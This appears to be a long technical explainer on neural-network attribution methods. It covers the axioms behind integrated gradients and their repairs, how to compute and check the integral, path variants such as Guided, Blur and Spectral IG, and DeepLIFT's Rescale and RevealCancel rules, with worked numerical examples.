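The 2017 paper's proof of completeness assumes only that the network's function is continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas point out that this is too weak. Cantor's staircase meets both conditions and climbs from 0 to 1, but its slope is 0 almost everywhere, so integrating the slope gives 0 instead of 1. They prove that completeness holds if the output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the input and the function has a gradient at almost every point of the path.

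Common networks satisfy the first condition but can violate the second. The function max(x_1, x_2) has no gradient anywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), because the two inputs are equal at every point on it. A uniform patch of sky in an image can produce such ties in a max-pooling layer when the baseline is black. In practice, software chooses one of the tied inputs and still returns a number.

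The claim that only path methods satisfy the four axioms has a more serious problem: Lundstrom and colleagues compared Friedman's cost-sharing setting with neural networks and found that his theorem does not carry over. In cost sharing, zero demand costs nothing, extra demand never lowers the cost, the cost function is smooth, and no one's share is negative. A network's output can fall when a feature increases, ReLUs make the output non-smooth, and attributions are often negative.

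Their counterexample uses F = x_1·x_2 again, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 0). The path goes from the baseline through (0, 1) and (1, 1) to the input. On the first leg, x_2 rises while x_1 is 0, so F does not change. On the second, x_1 rises to 1 and F rises by 1, so x_1 gets 1. On the third, x_2 returns to 0 and F falls by 1, so x_2 gets −1. The attributions (1, −1) add up to 0, which equals the change in F between the baseline and the input, and the method satisfies all four axioms. But F never decreases here when a feature increases, so neither a path without backward moves nor an average of such paths can produce a negative attribution. The result is also absurd, since x_2 gets −1 even though it has the same value in the input as in the baseline.

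To exclude such cases, Lundstrom and colleagues add an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no attribution be negative if the output never falls as features move from their baseline values towards their actual values. They prove that the methods satisfying all the axioms are exactly the averages over paths without backward moves. A smooth network has bounded slopes on a bounded range of inputs, so the main step of the proof is to add a linear function steep enough that the sum never decreases. They then apply Friedman's theorem to the sum and use linearity to subtract the attributions of the added function. The result extends to networks with ReLU and max units, provided that the paths do not run along the kinks. They leave open whether the original four axioms also admit methods that are not averages over any paths, including paths with detours.

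The repaired claim is weaker than it sounds in the 2017 paper, because it allows averages and so includes the Shapley value. But any method outside this family must still violate at least one of a short list of conditions, and a user can ask which one.

The symmetry theorem also has a gap, because symmetry preservation restricts the path only when the two features have equal values in the baseline and equal values in the input. Lerma and Lucas construct a path that is straight when the values match and curved otherwise. From (0, 0) to (1, 0.5), its halfway point is (0.4375, 0.1875), while the straight line's is (0.5, 0.25). They call the construction artificial and see no reason to give up the straight line without a justification.

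*Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) chooses a path that adapts to the network in order to remove noise. It keeps symmetry by moving symmetric features with equal values together at every point. The simple argument for linearity no longer works, because it assumes that the path is the same for all networks.

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) closes the gap with an axiom called affine scale invariance. For example, if someone converts a temperature input from Fahrenheit to Celsius and adjusts the baseline and the model to match, the attributions must stay the same. A path method can satisfy this axiom only if all its paths are stretched copies of one path from all zeros to all ones. On that path, every feature starts at zero and ends at one, so symmetry preservation forces the path to be straight. The paper also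 gives three other sets of conditions and proves that only integrated gradients meets each set.

| Compared with | Conditions | What the distinctive condition requires |
|---|---|---|
| Other single paths without backward moves | Symmetry preservation, affine scale invariance | Changing a feature's units leaves the attributions unchanged |
| Baseline methods in general | Linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality | If the output depends only on the sum of the features, attributions from a zero baseline are proportional to the features' values |
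| Baseline methods in general | Linearity, completeness, dummy, symmetric monotonicity | If one feature's slope is everywhere at least as large as another's, it gets at least as much attribution per unit of change |
| Baseline methods in general, for smooth functions | A rule for products of powers, continuity | A product such as x_1²·x_2, with a baseline of zero, is split in proportion to the exponents, here 2 to 1 |

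The third set of axioms needs a small addition for ReLU networks, such as non-decreasing positivity. These theorems are sound, unlike the original ones, but their conditions are more specific. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that proportionality seems more sensible for sharing costs than for explaining networks. The condition on products nearly assumes the result, because it prescribes the attributions that integrated gradients gives for simple functions and extends them to other functions by continuity.

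### What the axioms leave open

A uniqueness theorem is convincing only to readers who accept its axioms, and other reasonable axioms lead to different methods. An early example from economics is *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus* (Friedman and Moulin, 1995), which starts from dummy and additivity, a weaker form of linearity. Adding scale invariance and a rule much like proportionality leaves only the Aumann–Shapley method. Replacing that last rule with demand monotonicity, under which asking for more never lowers a party's bill, leaves the family of random-order methods, which includes the Shapley value.

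The axioms rule out some artifacts of the attribution method, such as a zero for a feature that alone changed the output, but not all of them. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that without axioms nobody can tell whether an odd attribution comes from the data, the network or the method, but they claim too much when they say that their approach "rules out artifacts of the last type". For max(x_1, x_2) with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives the entire output to x_1 at the input (1, 0.99) and to x_2 at (0.99, 1). The Shapley value gives about half to each feature at both inputs. Both methods satisfy all six axioms and use the same function, input and baseline, so the disagreement can only come from the methods.

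The same example shows that the axioms don't guarantee stability. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that when a network contains ReLU or max units, a small change in the input can change its integrated gradients very sharply. They can bound this change if the network's gradient varies gradually.

A deeper objection is that the axioms don't specify the purpose of an attribution. An investor deciding where to put the next dollar needs the gradient, although the gradient violates sensitivity. An engineer studying how a particular network computes its output may want different explanations for two equivalent networks. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn discuss the function x_1^100·x_2, with each feature measured from its baseline. At the input (2, 2), the Shapley value splits the output equally, which they call naive, while integrated gradients assigns 100/101 of the output to x_1. But setting either feature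 to its baseline makes the output zero, so the equal split is reasonable for someone asking which features are necessary for the output. A later impossibility theorem shows that complete and linear methods can fail on even simple questions about a network's behaviour.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think a single best method is unlikely. In their view, the more specialised axioms describe the situations in which integrated gradients is preferable, and they expect other situations to require properties that it lacks. This is a better defence of the method than claiming uniqueness, because it lets the user start from a purpose and work out which axioms it requires.

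In *Integrated Gradient Correlation*, Lelièvre and Chen (2024) wanted to know which regions of the brain's visual cortex carry information about an image, using networks that predict properties of the image from brain scans. Their scores had to add up over any region and be comparable between models, so they required completeness and implementation invariance. Integrated gradients and a version of the Shapley value both met these requirements and gave no significantly different results on their data. They chose integrated gradients because it took much less computation.

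## Computing integrated gradients

Integrated gradients multiplies each feature's distance from the baseline by the average slope of the output on the straight line from the baseline to the input. For a network F, an input x and a baseline x', the attribution of feature i is

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x'_i) × ∫_0^1 ∂F(x' + α(x − x'))/∂x_i dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. Nobody can solve this integral by hand for a real network, so Sundararajan and colleagues replace it with an average over m points on the line:

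IG_i(x) ≈ (x_i − x'_i) × (1/m) × Σ_{k=1}^{m} ∂F(x' + (k/m)(x − x'))/∂x_i

The computation has five steps:

1. Choose the score F and the baseline x', and run the network on x and x' to get F(x) and F(x').
2. Build m inputs at equal intervals along the line. With a black baseline, these are copies of the photograph that go from nearly black to full brightness.
3. Compute the gradient of the score at each of them. No gradient depends on another, so software can process the inputs as a batch.
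4. Average the m gradients feature by feature, and multiply each average by x_i − x'_i.
5. Add up the attributions and compare the total with F(x) − F(x'). If the two differ too much, increase m and repeat from step 2.

With m = 1 and a baseline of zero, the approximation uses only the gradient at the input, so the result is gradient × input, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*.

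### A worked example

The saturated network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) has slope 1 below x = 1 and slope 0 above it. The average slope from the baseline 0 to the input 2 is 1/2, so the exact attribution is 2 × 1/2 = 1, which equals the change in the output.

With m = 10, the sum uses the slopes at 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 2. Software usually sets the slope of a ReLU at its kink to 0, so the slope at 1 counts as 0. Four of the ten slopes are then 1, and the attribution is 2 × 4/10 = 0.8. With m = 100, 49 of the slopes are 1 and the attribution is 0.98.

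Taking the slope at the middle of each interval can be more accurate. With m = 4, the midpoints are 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75, and the attribution is exactly 1. This is partly luck, since with m = 5 one midpoint falls on the kink and the attribution is 0.8 again.

The completeness gap is the difference between the sum of the attributions and F(x) − F(x'), here 0.2 for m = 10 and 0.02 for m = 100. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that, for a smooth function, the gap equals the numerical error in the total. But errors in individual attributions can cancel. For f(x_1) − f(x_2), with both inputs going from 0 to 2, the exact attributions are 1 and −1, while ten steps give 0.8 and −0.8. Both pairs add up to 0, so the gap is 0 although each attribution is off by a fifth. So although a large gap shows that m is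 too small, a small gap doesn't show that every attribution is accurate. A useful second test is to double m and check whether the individual values change.

A small gap also does not show that the baseline was a good choice. With a baseline of 1.5 instead of 0, f is 1 at both the baseline and the input, so the attribution and the gap are both 0. The calculation is correct, but it hides the fact that x raised the output relative to a baseline of 0.

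### Steps and cost

The 20 to 300 steps that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend usually bring the approximation within 5 per cent. For a translation network they used 100 to 1,000, because its output is highly nonlinear. Later work gives similar figures for image networks and higher ones for some language models:

- *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) compared attributions at various step counts with those at 300 steps, and found 128 sufficient for AlexNet, an image classifier.
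- *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tried nine settings from 100 to 1,500 steps. The gap hardly changed beyond about 500 for the language models Falcon, Llama and Mistral, but Qwen converged more slowly and got 1,000.

These counts are a starting point, and the gap for the network at hand should decide. The error is largest where the slope changes quickly along the line. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) derives an approximate bound for a sum that takes each slope at the start of its interval:

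error ≲ ½ Σ_i |g'(α_i)| × (α_{i+1} − α_i)²

Here g is the quantity being integrated and g' is its rate of change. With equal spacing, doubling the number of points roughly halves the bound. The paper instead reduces the bound by moving the points, though increasing m is simpler. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) also concentrates points where the network's decision forms, which helps its own variant of the method, but it reports only a minor effect on ordinary integrated gradients.

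A saliency map needs one forward and one backward pass, while integrated gradients needs m of each. Batching the passes reduces the running time but not the total computation. Siwek, Stankowski and Stodolski (2026), in *Trust Oriented Explainable AI for Fake News Detection*, used 32 to 50 steps on news articles of up to 750 tokens. An explanation took 0.16 seconds on average for a convolutional network and 24.3 seconds for an LSTM, a recurrent network that must process tokens in sequence. Averaging over many baselines multiplies the computation again. *XU-RS* (2026) used 128 baselines for a language model, with 512 points for 123 of them and 2,048 for the other five, for a total of 73,216 gradients.

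### Noise along the straight line

Even with an accurate integral, heatmaps of photographs often show specks far from the object. *Guided Integrated Gradients* traces some of them to the straight-line path. In one example, the output barely changed over the last 70 per cent of the path, but the gradients there stayed large and pointed mostly in directions the path did not take. Pixels still receive attribution on such a stretch. If one background pixel has a slope of 2 and another a slope of −2, and both brighten by 0.7, they get 1.4 and −1.4 while the output stays the same. Checking completeness doesn't detect this, because the two cancel in the total. Each pixel's own contributions often add up along the path rather than averaging out, because gradients at different points tend to resemble each other.

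Calling this noise is a judgement, since the network does respond to those pixels on the darkened images. The objection is that it may respond to them differently on the photograph.

*IDGI* (2023) keeps the path used by integrated gradients but divides the credit differently. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes both methods as splitting the change in output at each step among the features. Integrated gradients splits it roughly in proportion to the slopes, and IDGI roughly in proportion to their squares. Suppose two features have slopes 3 and −1 and each increases by 0.1, so the output rises by 0.2. Integrated gradients assigns them 0.3 and −0.1, while IDGI assigns 0.18 and 0.02. IDGI produces a cleaner picture, but it gives the second feature positive credit even though that feature lowered the output, which is a serious drawback.

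### Guided and blurred paths

Most other remedies change the path, and with it the division of the total among the features. Guided Integrated Gradients (Guided IG) moves the pixels with small slopes first:

1. Start at the baseline and compute the gradient.
2. Among the pixels that have not yet reached their final values, pick the 10 per cent with the smallest absolute slopes.
3. Move only these towards their final values, until the summed distance of all pixels from the input has fallen by 1/m of its original size. If they arrive too soon, pick the next 10 per cent using the same gradient.
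4. Credit each pixel with its slope times the distance it moved, then compute a new gradient and repeat from step 2 until the image is complete.

The path changes pixels with steep slopes later, when their slopes may have fallen. Each step depends on the previous one, so software cannot compute the gradients for a single image in parallel.

The paper measured how well attributions separate the pixels inside human annotations from those outside, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On ImageNet photographs with an Inception network, Guided IG scored 0.712 and integrated gradients 0.655. But an edge detector, which ignores the network, scored 0.610, so the useful range is narrow. On retina photographs, Guided IG scored only 0.619, against 0.833 for integrated gradients. Forcing the path to return to the straight line at 20 anchor points raised the Guided IG score to 0.863. Another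 test uses no human annotations. It reveals only the highest-ranked regions and measures the network's confidence. The scores were 0.499 for integrated gradients, 0.516 for Guided IG and 0.546 for Guided IG with 20 anchors, a smaller gain.

Besides symmetry preservation, Guided IG satisfies completeness, dummy and implementation invariance. (Sarpong and Commey are wrong that it loses symmetry, and they describe its selection rule the wrong way round.) Linearity fails, as a small example shows. Let the baseline be (0, 0) and the input (1, 1), and compare these functions:

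| Function | Feature that moves first | Attributions |
|---|---|---|
| A = x_1·x_2 + 0.1x_1 | x_2 | 1.1 and 0 |
| B = 0.2x_2 | x_1 | 0 and 0.2 |
| A + B | x_1 | 0.1 and 1.2 |

Linearity would require attributions of 1.1 and 0.2 for the sum. Adding a small term for x_2 reversed the order and moved almost all the credit to the other feature. Guided IG also depends on the features' units, because it compares their slopes. This matters little for pixels, which share a unit, but a lot for a table of ages and incomes.

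Blur IG, introduced in *Attribution in Scale and Space* (Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan, 2020), starts from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph and sharpens it step by step. At each step, it multiplies each pixel's gradient by the change in that pixel. Gaussian blurring removes edges and textures without creating new ones, whereas a path from a random-noise image can introduce shapes that were never in the photograph. The user doesn't need to choose a separate baseline, but must set a maximum blur strong enough to erase the content.

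The blur path also shows the scale at which the network recognises something. In Xu and colleagues' examples, most of the attribution for a steel arch bridge arose while the image was still quite blurred, whereas most of the attribution for a Maltese dog arose only when the fine detail appeared. On ImageNet, Blur IG scored 0.738 for agreement with human-drawn boxes, compared with 0.710 for integrated gradients with a black baseline.

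Blur IG satisfies completeness, dummy, linearity and implementation invariance, because its path depends only on the image. It does not preserve symmetry, since two pixels with equal values can have different neighbours and so blur differently. Xu and colleagues argue that it makes little sense to require symmetry where the position of a feature matters.

### Paths near real data and Spectral IG

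A half-dark photograph is also unlike most training images. *Manifold Integrated Gradients* (2024) uses a generative model, which turns short codes into realistic images. It follows a curve through those codes so that each intermediate image stays plausible. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) bends the path according to the gradients of the network being explained, so it needs no generative model. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) replaces the single input at each point on the path with a distribution and integrates the expected output.

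In May 2026, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) proposed a cheaper path in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*. Spectral IG works as follows:

1. For each colour channel, subtract the baseline from the image. Singular value decomposition writes the resulting grid as a sum of simple patterns, each the product of one column and one row of numbers. The singular value σ_i gives the strength of pattern i, and σ_1 is the largest.
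2. Fade in pattern i between the fractions s_i and s_i + ω of the path, where s_i = (1 − ω)(1 − σ_i/σ_1). The overlap ω is 0.4 by default.
3. At each step, multiply the gradient by the change in the image, pixel by pixel, and add up the products.

The strongest pattern fades in over the first 40 per cent of the path, a pattern half as strong fades in between 30 and 70 per cent, and the weakest fades in over the last 40 per cent. In photographs, strong patterns mostly carry broad shapes, while weak ones mostly carry texture and noise. With ω = 1, all patterns fade in together and the method becomes integrated gradients.

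Kim and colleagues compared the methods by adding pixels in order of attribution and, separately, removing them in that order. A good ranking raises the network's confidence quickly in the first test and lowers it quickly in the second. The scores below are the difference between the two results on ImageNet, so higher is better.

| Method | ResNet18 | VGG16 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.159 | 0.240 | 0.192 |
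| Manifold IG | 0.160 | 0.235 | 0.194 |
| Guided IG | 0.251 | 0.281 | 0.303 |
| Blur IG | 0.312 | 0.326 | 0.347 |
| Spectral IG | 0.342 | 0.374 | 0.378 |

Keeping the path near real images made almost no difference here, which counts against the idea that unnatural intermediate images cause most of the trouble. Spectral IG did not always score best. On pet photographs with ResNet18, it scored 0.521 and Blur IG scored 0.546. Spectral IG took 1.21 seconds per image with 200 steps, compared with 1.05 for integrated gradients. Kim and colleagues caution that the mathematical argument for their path does not show that its attributions are more faithful to the network.

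This path preserves completeness, dummy and implementation invariance. It also preserves linearity, because it doesn't depend on the network. Kim and colleagues prove a different kind of symmetry, in which the heatmap flips or rotates with the image if flipping or rotating the image never changes the output. Two pixels with equal values can still change differently along the path. Suppose an image has 1, 1 in the top row and 1, 0 in the bottom row, and the baseline is black. At 40 per cent of the path, the top row is 1.16 and 0.74 and the bottom row is 0.74 and 0.41. The black pixel turns grey and then black again, so it can receive attribution even though its value is the same in the baseline and the image. This can't happen with the straight line or Guided IG.

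### Text

Text is made of discrete tokens, so the path runs through their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a language model. Siwek and colleagues, for example, started from a text made entirely of padding tokens and moved all the embeddings towards their real values simultaneously. Halfway along, the embedding at the position of "good" lies between the embeddings for padding and "good", and usually matches no word. The model never had to process such points in training, so its gradients there may mean little.

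*Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) therefore bends the path through points close to real words, while each number in the embedding still only increases or only decreases along the path. It beat integrated gradients and other gradient methods in eight of nine settings. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) places evenly spaced points on the straight line, then shifts them using the nearest words. Both paths satisfy completeness in principle, but a limited vocabulary may leave large jumps between points, so it is especially important to check the completeness gap.

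*Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) moves one word at a time from a mask token to its actual embedding and keeps the others unchanged, because moving all the words at once also alters the context of the word being explained. Language models learn to fill in the mask token during training. But by completeness, the attributions over one word's embedding add up to the change in output from masking that word, which two forward passes can compute without gradients. As with any method that removes one feature at a time, saturation can leave important words with zero attribution. The word totals also need not add up to the difference in output between the full sentence and a fully masked one.

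Paths designed for images may not work well on other kinds of data. In a pilot study on text classification, Kim and colleagues found that Spectral IG came close to matching integrated gradients only with a large overlap, which makes the two paths nearly the same.

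## Computing DeepLIFT scores

DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures) runs the network once on the baseline and once on the input, and records how much each unit's activation changed. A single backward pass then divides the change in the output among the input features. Integrated gradients, by contrast, needs gradients at many points between the baseline and the input because the slope can change anywhere between them.

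### Multipliers and their chain rule

For any unit t, let Δt be its activation on the input minus its activation on the baseline. DeepLIFT gives each feature x_i a contribution C(x_i, t) to this change, and the contributions must add up to Δt. This is completeness, under the name summation-to-delta. The multiplier is the contribution per unit of change in the feature:

m(x_i, t) = C(x_i, t) / Δx_i

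It resembles a slope, but over a finite change. If the features reach an output z through hidden units y_j, the multipliers combine as slopes do:

m(x_i, z) = Σ_j m(x_i, y_j) × m(y_j, z)

This chain rule does not hold in general for ratios of finite changes. Shrikumar and colleagues adopt it as a definition in their 2017 paper and prove that it preserves the totals. Since the features' contributions to each hidden unit add up to Δy_j and the hidden units' contributions to the output add up to Δz, the features' contributions to the output also add up to Δz. How this total is divided among the features depends on the rules for single units.

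### The Linear and Rescale rules

The Linear rule covers dense and convolutional layers. If y = b + Σ_i w_i x_i, then Δy = Σ_i w_i Δx_i, so the multiplier of x_i is its weight w_i. The bias b is the same for the input and the reference, so it cancels. Koenen and Wright (2023) point out in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* that this prevents the bias from absorbing part of the credit, which can happen in layer-wise relevance propagation.

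The Rescale rule covers a nonlinearity with one input, y = h(z), such as a ReLU or a sigmoid. Since z is the only input, it must receive the whole change:

m(z, y) = Δy / Δz

If Δz is close to zero, the ratio becomes numerically unstable, so software uses the ordinary slope, which the ratio approaches.

In the saturated network 1 − ReLU(1 − x), with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0. The ReLU's multiplier is the ratio of these changes, −1/−2 = 1/2, although its slope at the input is 0. Multiplying by the weights of −1 before and after the ReLU gives x a multiplier of 1/2. The contribution of x is then 1/2 × 2 = 1, the full change in the network's output. The rule also works just above the threshold of max(x − 10, 0). At x = 10.01 it gives a contribution of 0.01, which equals the output, while gradient × input gives 10.01.

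### Two networks with the same function

Rescale violates implementation invariance, and Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate this with two small networks:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x_1) − 1 − ReLU(x_2))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x_1 − 1) − ReLU(x_2))

Both compute ReLU(x_1 − 1 − ReLU(x_2)) when x_1 is at least 1 and return 0 when x_1 is below 1. The output is 1 at the input (3, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0).

| Quantity | Network f | Network g |
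|---|---|---|
| Multiplier of the ReLU fed by x_1 | 3/3 = 1 | 2/3 |
| Multiplier of the ReLU fed by x_2 | 1/1 = 1 | 1/1 = 1 |
| Input to the outer ReLU, from baseline to input | −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Multiplier of the outer ReLU | 1/2 | 1/1 = 1 |
| Rescale, x_1 | 3 × 1 × 1/2 = 1.5 | 3 × 2/3 × 1 = 2 |
| Rescale, x_2 | 1 × (−1) × 1/2 = −0.5 | 1 × (−1) × 1 = −1 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.5 and −0.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 |

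Integrated gradients follows the line (3t, t), on which both networks compute ReLU(2t − 1). The output rises only in the second half of the line, where its slopes with respect to the two inputs are 1 and −1. Their averages over the whole line are 1/2 and −1/2, and multiplying these by the distances 3 and 1 gives attributions of 1.5 and −0.5.

Rescale goes wrong on g because it uses only values at the baseline and the input. Between these two points, the input to g's outer ReLU goes from 0 to 1, so the rule treats the unit as active throughout. But along the straight line connecting them, the ReLU's input first drops to −1/3 and becomes positive only halfway along.

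This is a problem when a user compares two networks. If a retrained model gives x_1 a score of 2 instead of 1.5, the model may have learned a different function or merely arranged the same one differently, and the user can't tell which from the scores. A person who reads scores as facts about the inputs, such as which DNA letters matter to a cell, should therefore check that they stay about the same after retraining. The problem doesn't arise when explaining one trained network. Its scores are the same every time, and both sets of scores add up to 1. The scores for g even reflect its construction, since its threshold of 1 applies only to x_1.

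### RevealCancel and the minimum of two inputs

Rescale can also hide a feature when positive and negative contributions cancel inside a unit. Shrikumar and colleagues use a network that computes the smaller of two inputs:

min(x_1, x_2) = x_1 − ReLU(x_1 − x_2)

At the input (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0), the ReLU's input goes from 0 to −2 and its output stays at 0. Its multiplier is therefore 0, so neither input gets any contribution through the ReLU. x_1 gets the network's whole output of 1 through its direct connection, and x_2 gets 0, even though setting x_2 to 0 would reduce the network's output to 0.

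The RevealCancel rule separates the positive and negative parts of the change. In a linear layer, Δz⁺ is the sum of all the positive terms w_i Δx_i and Δz⁻ is the sum of all the negative ones. The nonlinearity h then gives each part its average effect over the two orders in which they can arrive. With z' for the baseline value of z:

Δy⁺ = ½ [h(z' + Δz⁺) − h(z')] + ½ [h(z' + Δz⁻ + Δz⁺) − h(z' + Δz⁻)]

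Δy⁻ = ½ [h(z' + Δz⁻) − h(z')] + ½ [h(z' + Δz⁺ + Δz⁻) − h(z' + Δz⁺)]

The multipliers are Δy⁺/Δz⁺ for the positive part and Δy⁻/Δz⁻ for the negative part. The numerators, Δy⁺ and Δy⁻, are Shapley values with the two parts as the players.

In the example, Δz⁺ = 1 comes from x_1 and Δz⁻ = −3 comes from x_2. If the positive part is added first, it raises the ReLU's output by 1, and the negative part then brings it back to 0. If the negative part is added first, neither part changes the output. Averaged over the two orders, the positive part contributes 0.5 and the negative part contributes −0.5. The network subtracts the ReLU's output from x_1, so x_1 gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and x_2 gets −(−0.5) = 0.5.

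| Method | x_1 = 1 | x_2 = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rescale | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 0 |
| RevealCancel | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Shrikumar and colleagues call the first answer misleading because it obscures that both inputs are relevant. Sundararajan and colleagues consider x_1 the critical variable and the choice between the answers partly subjective. The first answer is useful for finding how to raise the output, since raising x_1 works and raising x_2 does not, while the second is useful for learning which inputs the output depends on.

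The even split is more stable, though. Where x_1 and x_2 are nearly equal, the attributions from Rescale and integrated gradients jump, as those from integrated gradients do for the maximum, while RevealCancel always gives each input half the minimum.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, asked people to divide credit in a similar case. Three men answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, and together they earned 5 dollars because the best score was 5. Shapley values give them 3, 2 and 0 dollars, whereas DeepLIFT's rule for maxima at the time gave all 5 dollars to the first man. The most common answer among 52 participants was much closer to the Shapley values than to DeepLIFT's division. This is some evidence about how people divide money, but it is little evidence about which attribution best describes a network.

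RevealCancel only approximates the Shapley value. It groups inputs that push a unit in the same direction and divides each group's credit among them in proportion to their size. For ReLU(x_1 + x_2 − 2) at (1, 2), with a baseline of zero, RevealCancel assigns 1/3 to x_1 and 2/3 to x_2. The Shapley value assigns 1/2 to each because the output is 0 when either input is at its baseline.

RevealCancel gives (1.5, −0.5) for both f and g, but its scores can still depend on how a function is implemented. For ReLU(x_1 − x_2) at (3, 1), the scores are 2.5 and −0.5. If an extra linear unit copies x_1 − x_2 before the ReLU, the copy rises by 2, so the ReLU has no negative part to separate and the scores become 3 and −1. Rescale gives 3 and −1 in both cases.

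### What changed between 2016 and 2017

The name DeepLIFT refers to two versions of the method. The 2016 preprint by Shrikumar and colleagues has one rule for nonlinearities, later named the Rescale rule, and does not separate positive from negative contributions. The 2017 paper added that separation and the RevealCancel rule. Criticism of "DeepLIFT" from that period, including the example with f and g, usually concerns the earlier version.

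The preprint also has rules that the later paper leaves out:

- For a maximum, such as max-pooling, the largest input gets the entire change. This rule can fail. If the inputs go from (2, 5) to (2, 1), the maximum falls by 3, and the rule assigns that fall to the first input, which didn't change. The 2017 paper lists maxima as an open question.
- For a product of two units, the multiplier of each is the other's baseline value plus half the other's change. If two factors go from 1 to 3 and from 2 to 4, the product rises by 10, of which the first gets 2 × 3 = 6 and the second 2 × 2 = 4.
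- For DNA, the preprint subtracts from the first layer's weights their mean over the four letters. Each position has a 1 for the letter present and 0 for the others, so adding the mean to the bias keeps the output the same. Weights of 5, 4, 4 and 3 for A, C, G and T become 1, 0, 0 and −1. With a baseline of zeros, an A then gets credit only for being better than the average letter.

The preprint also had less evidence. It presented heatmaps for small photographs and one DNA task, while the 2017 paper reported results measured over many examples.

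### Digits and simulated DNA

Shrikumar and colleagues also compared methods by erasing up to 157 pixels from images of a handwritten 8 to turn it into a 3 or a 6. They measured how far the log-odds moved towards the new digit on 1,000 images, using a convolutional network that classified 99.2 per cent of the test images correctly.

DeepLIFT with RevealCancel moved them furthest, and replacing RevealCancel with Rescale in various layers made the results worse. Guided Backpropagation did badly. Integrated gradients did about as well as gradient × input, so Shrikumar and colleagues infer that saturation and thresholds are not common problems on these digits. They computed the integral with only 5 or 10 intervals, but both gave similar results, so more would probably not have helped. DeepLIFT's advantage on this task therefore came from handling cancellation, and adding a baseline alone helped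 little.

Lundberg and Lee repeated the 8-to-3 conversion on 20 images and found that methods closer to Shapley values did better. Both experiments favor methods that predict the effect of removing many pixels together, but users may also want to know other things.

The DNA task has a known answer because Shrikumar and colleagues planted the patterns. They generated random sequences of 200 letters and inserted up to three copies of the patterns that two proteins, GATA1 and TAL1, bind to. Equal numbers of sequences had both patterns, only GATA1, only TAL1, or neither. One network learned three tasks, which were to recognise GATA1, TAL1, and the presence of both. The baseline gave each letter its background frequency, 0.3 for A and T and 0.2 for C and G, though averaging over shuffled sequences also gave sensible results.

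For each sequence, "Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences" adds up the scores over the five stretches that best match each pattern. A good method should give TAL1 high scores on its own task and low scores on the GATA1 task. On the joint task, both patterns should score highly, especially in sequences that contain both. Stronger matches should score higher than weaker ones.

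- Guided Backpropagation × input gave TAL1 positive scores on the GATA1 task. On the joint task, its scores were no higher when both patterns were present.
- With gradient × input and Guided Backpropagation × input, the scores jumped at a certain match strength and then hardly rose, so weak matches could get too much credit. This is the threshold problem in a trained network.
- Gradient × input, integrated gradients and Rescale sometimes gave strong TAL1 matches a score of zero or less on the joint task. RevealCancel never did.

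The last result fits the example of the minimum, since recognising that both patterns are present resembles taking the smaller of two signals.

However, using RevealCancel on every layer produced noisy scores. Using Rescale on the convolutional layers and RevealCancel only on the fully connected layer worked better. For example, suppose a ReLU's input is −2 at the baseline, and a positive change of 3 and a negative change of 2 bring it to −1. The unit is off in both runs, so Rescale passes back nothing. RevealCancel passes back 0.5 and −0.5, because the positive change alone would have switched the unit on. If the convolutional units detect patterns, the input to such a unit is probably only noise.

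The experiment is good evidence for using RevealCancel where features act together. But the method's inventors designed the test, and they justified mixing the rules only after reporting that the mixture did better. On digits, mixing in Rescale made the results worse, so users have no general guide to where each rule should be applied.

### DeepLIFT as a modified gradient

Ancona and colleagues showed that Rescale, like basic relevance propagation, only changes the slope at each nonlinearity. In place of h(z)/z, it uses

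(h(z) − h(z')) / (z − z')

which is the average slope between the baseline value and the actual one. Multiplying the resulting "gradient" by x − x' gives the DeepLIFT scores. If a network has no biases, h(0) = 0 and the baseline is zero, then z' is zero at every unit and the two methods coincide. Programmers can therefore implement either method by overriding the gradient of the nonlinearities, without writing new layers.

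Integrated gradients averages the slope of the whole network along the path, while Rescale averages the slope of each nonlinearity separately and then multiplies the averages. Rescale is faster, but the two methods are not equivalent, as g showed. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) proves that they agree within any single layer, so Rescale is integrated gradients applied layer by layer.

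Ancona and colleagues tested how closely DeepLIFT's Rescale rule matches integrated gradients in practice by removing random sets of features and comparing each change in output with the sum of the attributions for that set. They did this for 100 sets of each size on about a thousand examples per dataset. The two methods behaved very similarly on most networks, which makes Rescale a reasonable substitute when integrated gradients is too slow. On Inception V3, a large image network, all the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting whether a feature raised or lowered the output.

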